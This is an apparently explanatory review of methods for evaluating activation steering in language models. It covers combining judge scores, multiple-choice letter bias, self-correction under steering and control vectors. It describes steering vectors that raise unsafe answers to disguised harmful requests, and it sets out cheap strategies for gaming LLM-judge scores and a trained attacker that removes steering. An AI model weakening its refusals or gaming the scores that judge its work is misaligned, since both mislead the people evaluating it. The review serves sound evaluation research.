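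Siu and colleagues found that entanglement with reasoning was below 2% in every case, which may be little more than random error. Sprejer and colleagues found losses of 12 and 18 points, perhaps because they used a vendor's default, whereas Siu and colleagues' standard tests discarded any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's predictions on ordinary requests by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, steering was often more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. Steering only when the prompt resembled those the vector was meant for usually gave a better trade-off between effectiveness and entanglement, except for bias, where the prompts looked so much like ordinary requests that the system steered when it shouldn't have.

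One possible cause of entanglement is superposition, the idea that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts have to overlap. Siu and colleagues suggest this hypothesis but say their experiments can't confirm it.

Whatever causes the entanglement, it may be possible to remove some of it from a vector afterwards. Li and Kasneci tested how often models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests, most of them disguised to get past safety training. They averaged the results over three steered behaviours and seven kinds of test, then repeated the measurement with corrected vectors.

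| Model | No steering | Original vectors | Corrected vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 2.3% |

The correction removes one direction from the steering vector. For example, removing the suspected chatty tone from the bridge vector (3, 1) leaves (3, 0), which we can stretch back to the original length. In a real model nobody knows which direction to remove, so Li and Kasneci trained a direction to restore the model's usual refusals without losing the steering effect or making the model refuse harmless requests.

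The corrected vectors had about 105% of the original vectors' effect in Qwen 7B, 88% in Qwen 14B and 113% in Llama 8B. Refusals of ordinary requests barely changed. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, the corrected vectors caused at most about 4 points more refusals than the original ones.

The limits on the training were essential. When Li and Kasneci removed both limits for one vector in Llama 8B, the rate of unsafe answers fell slightly below its unsteered level. But the model's refusal rate on harmless requests rose by 50 percentage points, and the steering effect reversed. A test that used only harmful requests would have ranked this vector best.

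The correction did much less to reduce general damage. The original corrigibility vector lowered Llama 8B's GSM8K score by 6.8 points, and the corrected one lowered it by 6.7.

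## How should the scores be combined, and how can they be gamed?

Stronger steering often raises the concept score but lowers the others, so researchers have to combine the scores to pick the best method or strength. The formula they choose can change which method ranks first. It also determines which bad replies can score well, which matters most when researchers use the same score to choose their settings.

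### Four ways to combine the ratings

The simplest rule is the arithmetic mean, (c + i + f)/3, where c, i and f are the concept, instruction and fluency ratings, each 0, 1 or 2. Wu and colleagues use the harmonic mean instead:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which counts as 0 if any rating is 0.

| Ratings (concept, instruction, fluency) | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 2) | 1.67 | 1.5 |
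| (1, 1, 2) | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| (2, 0, 2) | 1.33 | 0 |

The last two replies have the same arithmetic mean, although one partly succeeds at everything and the other ignores the request.

An arithmetic mean also gives a lot of credit to steering that has no effect. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched, for each of 20 concepts, for the layer and steering strength that maximised the average of a concept score and a coherence score, both from 0 to 100. A perfectly coherent reply without the concept gets 50, and so does gibberish full of the concept. In a separate check of their judge, they multiplied the two scores and divided by 100, which gives both replies 0.

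The two rules can also give conflicting scores for real results. When Robertson and colleagues prompted a model to be apathetic, its concept score averaged 82 and its coherence score averaged 46. The arithmetic mean is 64, well above the score for doing nothing, but multiplying the averages gives only about 37.

A harmonic mean is much less strict if the scale doesn't start at zero. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, steered models towards explaining things by analogy and had a judge rate analogy quality, fluency and instruction-following from 1 to 5. A flawless explanation with no analogy would get (1, 5, 5), which has a harmonic mean of 2.14. On a scale from 0 to 2, those ratings become (0, 2, 2) and the harmonic mean is 0.

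Another option is to set a minimum for quality and then maximise the target effect. Hundia and colleagues, for example, required at least 29 of 32 replies to score 1 or more for fluency. Under this rule, up to three broken replies can still contribute to the behaviour score, and barely passing counts as much as perfect prose. The choice of cut-off probably made little difference, because most settings produced either very few broken replies or a large majority of them, though they didn't test other cut-offs. The lack of a minimum for relevance is a more serious weakness.

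Researchers can also avoid choosing a formula by publishing the whole trade-off curve. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with a separate input channel for steering and compared it with existing methods at 12 strengths. They plotted the concept score against quality, the harmonic mean of the instruction and fluency ratings. On one of the older models they used for comparison, difference-in-means vectors came close to the new model's concept score, but only at strengths where quality had collapsed, which a table of the highest concept scores would not show.

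If one method's curve is above another's everywhere, readers can prefer it without agreeing on a formula for combining the scores. Wu and colleagues found that ReFT-r1 had the highest concept score of any steering method at every level of the instruction score. If the curves cross, readers have to decide how much relevance they would give up for more of the concept.

### Combining before or after averaging

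Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe twice. One reply is a fluent essay about the Forth Bridge with no recipe, rated (2, 0, 2). The other is a good recipe that doesn't mention the bridge, rated (0, 2, 2). If we take the harmonic mean of each reply's ratings and then average the results, the score is 0. If we average the ratings across replies first, we get (1, 1, 2), which has a harmonic mean of 1.2. The second method makes steering look partly successful, even though neither reply did what the team wanted.

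The harmonic mean of the averages is never lower than the average of the harmonic means, so averaging the ratings before combining them never lowers a method's score. But it can make an improvement look smaller. Xu's average ratings for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model have a harmonic mean of 3.44 without steering and 3.99 with it, a gain of 0.55. Xu reports scores of 3.22 and 3.94, a gain of about 0.7. These are lower, as we would expect if Xu combined the ratings for each reply first. Averaging first would have inflated the unsteered score more than the steered one.

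Castillo and colleagues combine the instruction and fluency scores for each reply, so a reply that scores zero on either gets a combined score of zero. However, they average the concept score separately and plot it on the other axis of their chart. A point halfway along both axes could represent replies that are all mediocre, or a mixture of essays about a bridge that ignore a request for a recipe and ordinary recipes that don't mention the bridge. Yang and colleagues also average each measure separately before comparing methods. To rule out such a mixture, researchers can report the share of replies that score at least 1 on concept, instruction and fluency.

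### What a three-level scale hides

Three ratings with three levels each have 27 possible combinations, but their harmonic mean can take only five values: 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. Nineteen of the combinations score 0, so an otherwise perfect reply that lacks the concept gets the same score as gibberish. A score of 1.5 could mean that the concept was awkward, the reply was only partly relevant, or the prose was clumsy.

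Averaging these values can also hide differences that an operator might care a great deal about. Prompting, the best method Wu and colleagues tested, averaged 0.894. That average could come from about 45% of replies being perfect and the rest scoring 0, or from about 60% scoring 1.5 and the rest 0.

The scale also hides changes within a level. Because almost perfect language earns a 2 for fluency, steering can make good prose slightly stilted without lowering the rating. If the prose gets just bad enough to earn a 1, the combined score of an otherwise perfect reply drops from 2 to 1.5.

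A finer scale helps only if judges use it consistently. Robertson and colleagues had three judges score the same replies from 0 to 100 for the concept. The average score was 59.2 for a Gemma model, 47.7 for GPT-4.1 mini and 40.1 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. A score of 50 would therefore be below average for the Gemma model but above average for the other two.

### The cheapest way to raise each score

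Suppose again that the target is the Forth Bridge and the user wants a pasta recipe. The ratings below are what the rubric by Wu and colleagues seems to require, not experimental results.

| Reply | Likely ratings | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bridge", repeated 50 times | (1, 0, 0) | 0.33 | 0 |
| "Pasta on the bridge", repeated 50 times | (1, 1, 0) | 0.67 | 0 |
| A good recipe with no bridge | (0, 2, 2) | 1.33 | 0 |
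| "You want a pasta recipe. Pasta is a popular dinner." | (0, 2, 2) | 1.33 | 0 |
| A good recipe, then "The Forth Bridge is in Scotland." | (1, 2, 2) | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| The restated request, then the same sentence about the bridge | (1, 2, 2) | 1.67 | 1.5 |

Repeating a keyword is the easiest way to raise a word count, and this happened in Xu's experiments. At a strength of 2, the original analogy vector made a Gemma model write "imagine" 37 to 40 times, compared with at most twice without steering. A count of analogy words would have made this look like the best setting. But the harmonic mean fell from 3.0 to 1.4, close to the minimum of 1, so the combined score worked as intended in this case. The direction for the word "imagine" made up about 10% of the vector's length, and removing it reduced the uses of "imagine" to between 3 and 6.

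The harmonic mean gives a loop a combined score of 0 only if its fluency rating is 0. If researchers measured fluency by perplexity instead, the loop about pasta and the bridge could get an excellent fluency score because its text is predictable, and its combined score might then be fairly good.

The easiest way for a steered model to keep its instruction and fluency ratings high is to ignore the concept, and instruction-tuned models did roughly this in experiments by Macocco and colleagues. Such replies correctly score 0 under the harmonic mean, but two-thirds of the maximum under the arithmetic mean.

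A reply that only restates the request can get a 2 for instruction because, under the rubric by Wu and colleagues, that score depends only on whether the reply is on topic. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) changes the rubric to score whether the reply attempts the task, which should rule out restatements. But the revised rubric doesn't score the quality of the answer, so a recipe with instructions to boil the pasta for an hour could still get a 2.

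The gaming strategy that scores best under the harmonic mean is adding an irrelevant mention of the concept. Cowley and colleagues' rubric explicitly gives a passing mention or a one-sentence aside a 1 for the concept, and the original rubric has much the same effect. A model that answered every request well and then added an unrelated sentence about the bridge would average 1.5, far above prompting's 0.894 and almost three times ReFT-r1's score.

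This pattern would be easy to produce with a prompt but hard to produce with a vector that pushes equally on every token. Wu and colleagues created their prompting baseline by telling a language model to write a prompt that ensures replies mention the concept, "even if it doesn't directly answer the question or seems out of context". Some of prompting's lead could therefore come from irrelevant mentions, though the published scores don't show how much. To find out, one could delete the sentences that mention the concept and check how often the rest of the reply still reads as a complete answer.

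### Choosing settings with the judge that reports the result

Suppose that at a strength of 4, a vector's replies should score 1.2 and the judge gives them 1.2. At a strength of 8 they should score only 0.8, but the judge overrates irrelevant mentions and gives them 1.4. A researcher who trusts the judge will choose 8. Testing that strength on new prompts helps rule out a lucky result, but it won't reveal this mistake, because the judge will overrate irrelevant mentions there too.

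Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 strengths for each concept using five requests, and reported the scores on five others. This helps guard against luck, but GPT-4o-mini rated the responses to both sets of requests. Xu chose the layer using 100 separate prompts, then reported the best of five strengths on the 300 test prompts. Cowley and colleagues reported each vector's highest score across the strengths they tried, using the same 12 prompts for every strength. Taking the highest score matters less for their conclusions, since they used these scores mainly to check their vectors before studying how the vectors were arranged.

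The more settings researchers try, the more chances they have to find one that the judge overrates. Robertson and colleagues ran 50 trials per search, over every layer and nine strengths, with an optimiser that used earlier results to choose what to try next. Every trial used the same 100 questions and the same judge, and they reported the best score from the search. This is a reasonable way to compare how quickly different searches find a high score, which was their main purpose, but it's weaker evidence of how good the chosen setting is.

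They also dropped a third score, for relevance, because it was highly correlated with coherence at the settings the optimiser chose, and collapsed when coherence did. But a reply can lose relevance while staying coherent, like the essay about the bridge. Their coherence question partly covers this, since the judge has to consider the answer in the context of the question. Even so, a correlation found in one set of experiments may not hold once an optimiser isn't rewarded for relevance.

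Training can exploit a judge's flaws more than choosing among a few dozen settings can, because each update can move the model further towards whatever the judge rewards. Castillo and colleagues used a judge to train an attacker, a small language model. The attacker added text to users' requests to make the steered concept disappear. It earned a reward when the concept score fell, but nothing if fluency dropped below a minimum. A small local judge supplied the rewards, while GPT-5.6 Luna gave every score in the paper.

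An attacker that learned only to fool the local judge would gain nothing in the reported results. However, Castillo and colleagues had fine-tuned the local judge on GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings, so the two judges may share mistakes. If the attacker learns to exploit the local judge's quirks rather than how to remove the concept well, the steering will also look more robust than it is. The attacker broke only 2 of 37 steered concepts under the new model's main steering method, which could mean that the steering is very robust, that the attacker was weak, or some of both.

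### Has anyone shown that this happens?

Judges make mistakes that a search could exploit, such as the +3 for a broken reply and the sad words that counted as evil. But these errors appeared in ordinary evaluations, and none of these studies shows a search exploiting such an error to get a higher score, so the risk is inferred from how the metrics work.

To demonstrate gaming, researchers need to show that the judge score they optimise keeps rising while a trustworthy independent measure stays flat or falls. For example, if the judge score rises from 70 to 85 over 50 trials, but careful human ratings of the chosen settings stay at 60, the search has probably found settings that raise the score without improving the steering.

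Robertson and colleagues' comparison of three judges is partly reassuring. All three chose the same best combination of layer and strength for 9 of the 20 concepts, two of the three agreed on another 7, and each chose a different one for the remaining 4. Their best scores for each concept had a correlation of at least 0.90 between every pair of judges, so they largely agreed about which concepts were easy to steer.

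However, these replies came from a fixed grid of settings rather than the 50-trial searches. Judges that agree on the grid may still disagree on settings that an optimiser chose because one judge scored them highly. A stricter test would have the other two judges score the replies from each search's winning setting.

### Defences and their limits

A second judge is most useful if researchers consult it only after they have chosen the final settings. If they retune the vector after seeing a low score, they are optimising for the second judge too. A second judge also can't correct for a rubric that rewards irrelevant mentions.

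Hidden metrics, which play no part in choosing the settings, can catch some of these strategies. Researchers could measure repetition, reply length, or how often the concept appears only in the last sentence. Cowley and colleagues checked their temperature vectors without a judge, by searching the reply for the target number. The success rate in Fahrenheit was 3% to 20%, depending on the layer, which fits the judge's low average scores of 0.12 to 0.34 out of 2.

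Simple metrics like these can detect only the failures their designers thought of. A reply that listed every temperature from −10 to 240 would pass the number check. A hidden metric also stops being hidden once researchers use it to choose between vectors.

Reading a random sample of replies can reveal failures that nobody expected. The sample has to be random because the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies may not be typical. It also has to be large enough to include uncommon failures. If 5% of replies contain some trick, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of including none of them, and a sample of 60 has about a 5% chance.

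The judge may underrate steering compared with human raters. Xu asked 15 people to rate explanations of 30 concepts for analogy quality, without telling them which were steered. They gave literal explanations an average of 1.32 out of 5 and steered ones 3.16. The judge's averages for the same three models, over all 300 test concepts, were about 2.7 and 3.3, a much smaller difference. The raters used the judge's rubric and rated only the analogies, so their scores don't measure whether the explanations were correct. One steered reply describes a sound wave as a train, then a giant wave of energy, then a small ripple in a pond. It is recognisably an analogy, but the literal answer would probably have been more useful to someone who wanted to understand sound.

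## Does a better multiple-choice score mean that behaviour changed?

Researchers can avoid the mistakes of LLM judges by asking the model questions with fixed answers. Multiple-choice tests are the main way of evaluating steering, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They need few resources and are precise. But a score can improve while the model keeps choosing the same answers, and some steering vectors push the model towards a particular letter rather than the answer it stands for.

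### How the scoring works

Suppose we ask a model what to see near Edinburgh and offer (A) the Forth Bridge or (B) a museum. The prompt ends with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter, and we compare the probabilities of the two letters:

m = log p(A) − log p(B).

The effect of steering is m with steering minus m without it, averaged over many questions. Raj instead rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1, which gives p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

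Either score takes one pass through the model and needs no generated text or judge. It is the same every time, and it can show a rise from 1% to 2% that would take thousands of sampled answers to detect reliably. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), which proposes a new steering method, includes a two-option test of truthfulness to check that its results don't depend on a biased judge.

The same sensitivity lets the score rise when no answer changes. Here are three invented questions, with the rescaled probability of choosing the bridge:

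| Without steering | With steering | Change in m | Does the preferred answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | +3.21 | No |
| 90% | 99% | +2.40 | No |
| 45% | 55% | +0.40 | Yes |

Only the smallest gain changes the preferred answer. The first gain would still matter if the model sampled its answers at random, but someone who always takes the most probable answer would see no difference.

Rescaling can also hide that a steered model has mostly stopped answering with a letter. If steering leaves A with a probability of 0.003 and B with 0.001, the rescaled score is 0.75, although the model would write something else 99.6% of the time. Researchers should also report how many preferred answers changed and the total probability of the listed options. Hundia and colleagues counted preferred answers and found that many changed. Steering a Gemma model towards immediate rewards raised the share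 of matching answers from 24% to 98% on 50 test questions.

Some tests described as open-ended work in much the same way. *Where to Steer* (2026) scores steering by summing the log-probabilities of the tokens in a good response and subtracting the same sum for a bad one. Like the test by Pres and colleagues, this compares fixed texts, and the result also depends on their lengths. If steering lowered the log-probability of every token by 0.1, a 50-token response would lose 5 and a 20-token response would lose 2, so the shorter one would gain 3 relative to the longer one even though steering affected every token equally.

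### Meaning or letter?

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether steering vectors follow the meaning of an answer or its option letter. In its main dataset, NormBank, the model has to judge whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given context. On a boat, for example, cooking is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer.

They built each vector from pairs of contexts like these, always with A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They recorded the activation at the end of the prompt and subtracted the average for one label from the average for another. By then the model has read the options, so it may be about to write C for the chef and A for the engineer. The vector could therefore represent "expected rather than taboo", "C rather than A", or some of both.

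To test whether the vector favoured a meaning or a letter, the researchers kept the vector, layer and strength fixed and reassigned the letters. If A now means expected, B taboo and C normal, a vector for the meaning should favour A over B, while a vector for the letters should still favour C over A, even though C no longer means expected.

They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2) on up to 512 pairs for each of three contrasts: taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected. Any disturbance might change a model's preference between letters, so they subtracted the average effect of five random vectors of the same length. The table shows the average changes in m.

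| What A, B and C mean | Change for the original letters | Change for the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

A change of 4.63 multiplies the odds of the target answer by about 100, but that doesn't by itself show control over the model's judgement. In the second row, the original letters still gain 3.00 while the intended meaning loses 0.33. The original letters gain more than the intended meaning under all five reassignments.

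The vectors may still contain something about meaning. A vector that only raised C and lowered A would do worse than no steering in the second row, because A now means expected. In the two rows where all three letters change meaning, such a vector should on average lower the score for meaning by half as much as it raises the score for letters, assuming it doesn't affect the third letter. That would be a change of about −1.5, but the actual average is −0.65.

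If the letter effect L and the meaning effect M add, the averages for those two rows give L − M/2 = 3.04 and M − L/2 = −0.65, so L is about 3.6 and M about 1.2. Their sum, 4.8, is close to the 4.63 measured with the original letters. Roughly three-quarters of the original gain therefore seems to have come from the letters.

Confusion over the new letters doesn't seem to fully explain this result. The models weren't very good at the task even without steering, each averaging between 47% and 51% where guessing would score 33%. But when Gao and colleagues kept only the pairs that a model got right under all six assignments, the original letters still gained more than the meaning.

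They also reordered the options and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. In every model, the effect depended more on an option's label than on its position in the list. It was much weaker with new symbols, falling from 3.36 to 0.28 in Gemma when X, Y and Z replaced A, B and C. Much of the effect therefore seems specific to the letters A, B and C.

### A small part of the vector

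To find which part of each vector was responsible, Gao and colleagues calculated which small changes to an activation would most affect the model's preference between letters. Between 4 and 16 directions, depending on the model, covered most of these changes. They then split each steering vector into the part along those directions and the remainder.

The first part contained 15.4% of the vector's squared length. (In the bridge vector (3, 1), the second coordinate contains 1/10 of it.) Steering with the first part alone kept 96.3% of the letter effect, measured as a change in probability rather than log-probability. Steering with only the other part, which contained the remaining 84.6% of the squared length, kept 1.0% of the effect.

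Removing the small part didn't make the vector follow the meaning any better. Recording the activations before the model had read the question and options didn't help either. It removed 98.3% of the letter effect but also shrank the effect on meaning.

A more successful remedy was to build a vector under each of the six assignments and average them into a balanced vector. When the model had to answer with the word itself, such as "expected", the balanced vector raised the score by 3.91, compared with 2.85 for the ordinary one. With the original letters, it raised the score by only 1.26, compared with 4.62, so a researcher who tested only those letters would have wrongly chosen the ordinary vector.

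This matters less for the original CAA vectors. Panickssery and colleagues noticed that activations recorded at an answer letter always separate by whether the letter is A or B. But in their datasets, the answer that shows the behaviour is A about as often as B, so most of the difference between letters should cancel out. When Gao and colleagues swapped the letters in tests of the published vectors for hallucination and refusal, the effects were 0.94 to 1.10 times their original size.

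### Where meaning wins

The letters didn't gain more than the meaning in every model. MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Averaged over the four models, the letters gained more under all five reassignments, but in Qwen the meaning gained more each time. Qwen also followed meaning more than letters in the NormBank experiment with reordered options and new symbols.

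On Social Chemistry 101, where the model rates actions as bad, ok or good, steering had a larger average effect on meaning than on letters under all five reassignments. The task may explain this exception, but Gao and colleagues also steered three of the four models at earlier layers than they had used for NormBank, which could be part of the reason. When they varied the layer on NormBank, the effect on meaning was slightly larger halfway through the models, and the effect on letters was larger from about five-eighths of the way onwards. Panickssery's team found that layer 13 of 32 worked best in the smaller Llama 2 model, so their vectors act before the point where the effect on letters became larger in these newer models.

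Like CAA, inference-time intervention (ITI) followed the answer letters on NormBank in three models. Gao and colleagues left out the fourth, Llama, because ITI hadn't improved even its original score.

### From letters to sentences

A vector can pass the letter-swapping test and still fail to change what the model writes. Gao and colleagues reproduced the published CAA vectors for three behaviours in two Llama 2 models and collected 918 written replies to open questions. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash rated each reply from 0 to 10 for the behaviour, and the team used the median rating. Steering was twice as strong in the writing test, and the two columns use different scales. Only the direction and the uncertainty are therefore comparable.

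| Behaviour and model | Change in m on two-option questions | Change in writing (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, 13B | +3.81 | +2.72 (1.66 to 3.82) |
| Hallucination, 7B | +2.82 | +0.29 (−0.65 to 1.24) |
| Refusal, 13B | +3.76 | +0.10 (−0.16 to 0.44) |
| Refusal, 7B | +2.80 | −0.36 (−0.96 to 0.04) |
| Sycophancy, 13B | −0.66 | +0.49 (−0.04 to 1.13) |
| Sycophancy, 7B | −0.29 | +1.74 (1.00 to 2.55) |

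Steering refusal produces some of the largest gains on two-option questions but no clear change in writing. Steering sycophancy in the smaller model produces little gain on the questions but a clear change in writing, so a multiple-choice test can also miss an effect. There was a hint of this in the original CAA results, where steering the larger model towards sycophancy lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60, even though GPT-4 rated the written answers as more sycophantic. Raj also found that effects carried over unevenly to free writing.

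The open questions may have been a poor test of refusal. GPT-5.1 recorded an average change in refusal of 0.00, with an uncertainty that also rounded to 0.00. We might expect this if almost every reply was already at one end of the scale. If so, more borderline questions might have shown an effect.

The ratings look reliable. Two people rated 180 of the replies without knowing the model or strength. They differed by at least 3 points in 17 cases, which one of the paper's authors settled, also without knowing the model or strength. The judges' median had a correlation of 0.93 with the final human scores, and the two people's ratings had the same correlation with each other. Agreement on how to rank the replies was weakest for refusal, at 0.65.

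### Steering a summary

Summaries are a useful kind of free writing to test because they can be checked against a source text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) used difference-in-means vectors to try to change the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They tested 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

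Topic, sentiment and readability moved in the intended direction. In the smallest Llama model, average sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1 rose from −0.08 without steering to 0.20 at a steering strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. So steering can work outside multiple-choice tests. Toxicity barely changed until the strength was high enough to damage the text, perhaps because safety training had taught the models to avoid it.

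The sentiment scores don't show whether steering made the summaries less accurate. One article was about Finnair, an airline that had wrongly said it didn't fly over Ukraine. The unsteered summary reports the criticism that followed. When the model was steered towards positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, its summary says people praised Finnair for reassuring passengers, and contradicts itself about whether the airline flew over Ukraine. Steering would still count as a success if it were measured with a sentiment classifier, or with a question asking the model to choose between a cheerful summary and a gloomy one.

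Braun and colleagues found such inventions more often when steering sentiment than readability. But strong steering for readability also made summaries less faithful, according to GPT-5 mini, which rated 250 summaries at each steering strength. All three ratings run from 0 to 1.

| Strength | Simplicity | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
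| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

At a strength of 0.5, the summaries were simpler, with almost no loss of accuracy or fluency. Stronger steering didn't make them any simpler, and from a strength of 2 they were much less accurate and fluent. Scores based on one-letter answers couldn't have shown at what strength to stop.

These vectors came from pairs of short texts, not multiple-choice questions, so the study doesn't measure how well success on such questions carries over to writing. It also relied mostly on automatic measures, which may miss subtle factual errors.

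### When the model corrects itself

In free writing, the result can also depend on how much of the reply we score. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while steering it with an SAE feature for body positions. The model began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. Then, while still being steered, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation. An LLM judge scored how well each attempt answered the question, giving the first 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt lost marks partly for bringing in Snell's law, which is about how light bends.

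If we score only the first attempt, we will conclude that steering took over the reply, but if we score only the last, we will conclude that it mostly failed. A judge that checks the whole reply for body positions will find them even if the last attempt is mostly free of them.

The team steered five models with features unrelated to the question, at strengths chosen to lower the average score of the first attempt to about 30 out of 100. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 replies, and its last attempt scored higher than its first in 3.8% of all replies. The four smaller models restarted in at most 1.2% of replies and improved in under 1%. None of the 7,892 replies without steering contained a restart. These figures probably overstate how often models recover in ordinary use, because the team chose strengths at which the model could still recover, and chose the layer for the 70B model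 partly because the corrections there were easier to interpret.

Recovery this rare has little effect on the average score. Even if every improved reply gained 75 points, the mean would rise by less than 3. But when the prompt told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, it restarted in 31.7% of replies, and 14.8% of all replies improved. On the same assumption, that would raise the mean by up to 11 points. A short token limit, such as the 100 tokens per reply that Gao and colleagues used, could hide most of that increase.

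A model can correct an off-topic reply without detecting the interference with its activations, because reading the off-topic text is enough to prompt a correction. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of the model the first 500 to 2,000 characters of the off-topic replies. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases and then succeeded about 95% of the time. On matching prompts, the steered model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases and succeeded about half the time, so steering makes correction harder.

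It is less clear why the text becomes more relevant after the restart. With steering on, text that followed a natural correction scored 54.5 for relevance. Text that followed an on-topic passage of the same length that was written without steering scored 30.4, and text with no such passage before it scored 8.7. Having relevant text to continue from explains about half of the improvement. The rest could come from something inside the model that counteracts steering, or from the correction being a more helpful passage to continue from.

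The team counted only explicit restarts, such as "let me try again". They also tried using a judge to detect gradual recovery, but dropped it because a human rater gave an average of only 3.3 out of 10 to the replies that the judge had scored 8 or more. So nobody knows how often steered models gradually return to the subject. A one-letter answer can't reveal either kind of recovery, because it ends before the model has processed any text it generated under steering.

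### What multiple-choice tests are good for

Multiple-choice tests are appropriate when the model will be used to pick from a list, for example to sort job applications into "interview" and "reject". Even then, the letter assigned to each option should vary between questions, both when building the vector and when testing it, and some questions should ask for the answer in words.

Multiple-choice tests are also good for research that needs many measurements under controlled conditions. Gao and colleagues ran 108 combinations of meanings, symbols and orders on every test pair, which would have been very expensive with written replies and three judges.

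Methods developed on these tests sometimes also work for free writing. Hundia and colleagues ranked layers by how well the examples used to build the vector separate along it, which takes no extra steering runs. On two-option questions, trying only the top three layers achieved a median of 97% of the best layer's improvement, with 15 runs instead of 110. They then built new vectors from written replies and judged the model's free writing. The top three layers achieved a median of 90% to 100% of the best layer's improvement, depending on which tokens they used to build the vector. This is good evidence for the ranking method, though they didn't test whether the best layer for two-option questions is also the best layer for writing.

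The same team's detector, which used activations to judge individual answers, didn't carry over as reliably. Discarding vectors because of low multiple-choice scores is also risky, since it would have ruled out the sycophancy vector that worked in the smaller Llama 2 model. It is safer to use the scores to decide which vectors to test first, and to include a few low-scoring ones in the writing test.

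## Would a different vector have had the same effect?

A vector may change a model's behaviour as intended only because it was a large push. Suppose an assistant refuses 98% of harmful requests, and steering it with a vector labelled "compliance" lowers that to 60%. The drop doesn't show that the label is right. Refusals had almost no room to rise, so a push that scrambled the model's decisions would probably have lowered them too.

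An arbitrary vector is much less likely to make a model write about the Forth Bridge, because very few of the model's possible outputs mention the bridge. Controls therefore matter most when a behaviour has only a few possible outcomes, or when the unsteered model is already near one end of the scale.

### What each control rules out

Researchers steer with a matched control vector at the same layer and on the same prompts as the real vector, then compare the effects. Each kind of control tests a different alternative explanation for the real vector's effect.

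| Control | Rival explanation it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector of equal length | Any push this long would do it | The random vector may disturb the model much less |
| Random vector that is equally disruptive on unrelated prompts | Any push this disruptive would do it | Other meaningful directions may work as well |
| Vector rebuilt after randomly swapping the labels within each pair | The construction procedure would do it, whatever the labels | The rebuilt vector may resemble the real one |
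| The real vector, reversed | The push has the same effect in both directions | Vectors with the wrong label can reverse too |
| Vector for an unrelated concept, built the same way | Any change of meaning would do it | The concepts may be related inside the model |

A vector made from texts about tennis could serve as an unrelated control for the bridge vector. The Edinburgh Castle vector from the first section would be a stricter one.

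### Matching the disruption

Equal length is a poor match if the model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. A better match uses the divergence between the steered and unsteered models' predictions, whose full name is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible next token, we take its probability without steering, p, and with steering, q, and add up

KL = Σ p log(p/q).

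If the unsteered model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and steering changes these to 0.71 and 0.29, the divergence is

0.5 log(0.5/0.71) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.29) ≈ 0.10.

To match a random vector to the bridge vector, the researcher averages each vector's divergence over prompts unrelated to bridges, then adjusts the random vector's strength until the two averages are equal. For small pushes, the divergence grows with the square of the strength. Suppose the two vectors have the same length, and at α = 2 the bridge vector's divergence is 0.10 and the random vector's is 0.025. The random vector then needs α = 4 to reach 0.10. Without this adjustment, the bridge vector could outperform the random one simply because it disturbed the model four times as much.

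The match holds only for the prompts and number of tokens used to make it. The researcher also has to set the strengths without looking at the target behaviour, or the controls could end up unfairly weak.

### Random vectors can change behaviour

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model while it wrote stories. They took the steering vector from a probe trained to predict whether the next event would be social, meaning that it changes a relationship between characters. As a control, they steered with equal strength along one random direction at right angles to this vector. Another language model labelled the events in 100 stories for each condition. The table shows the change in the average share of social events, in percentage points, at the two highest steering strengths.

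| Direction of steering | Second-highest strength | Highest strength |
|---|---|---|
| Towards social events | +17.1 | +26.1 |
| Away from social events | −24.4 | −32.7 |
| Random | −6.6 | −7.8 |

About a quarter of the fall from steering away could therefore be an effect of steering the model at all, regardless of direction. The probe's direction still had a much larger effect than the random one, both when steering toward and when steering away. But Jung and colleagues tested only one random direction, which they call a limited control, and another might have accounted for more of the fall.

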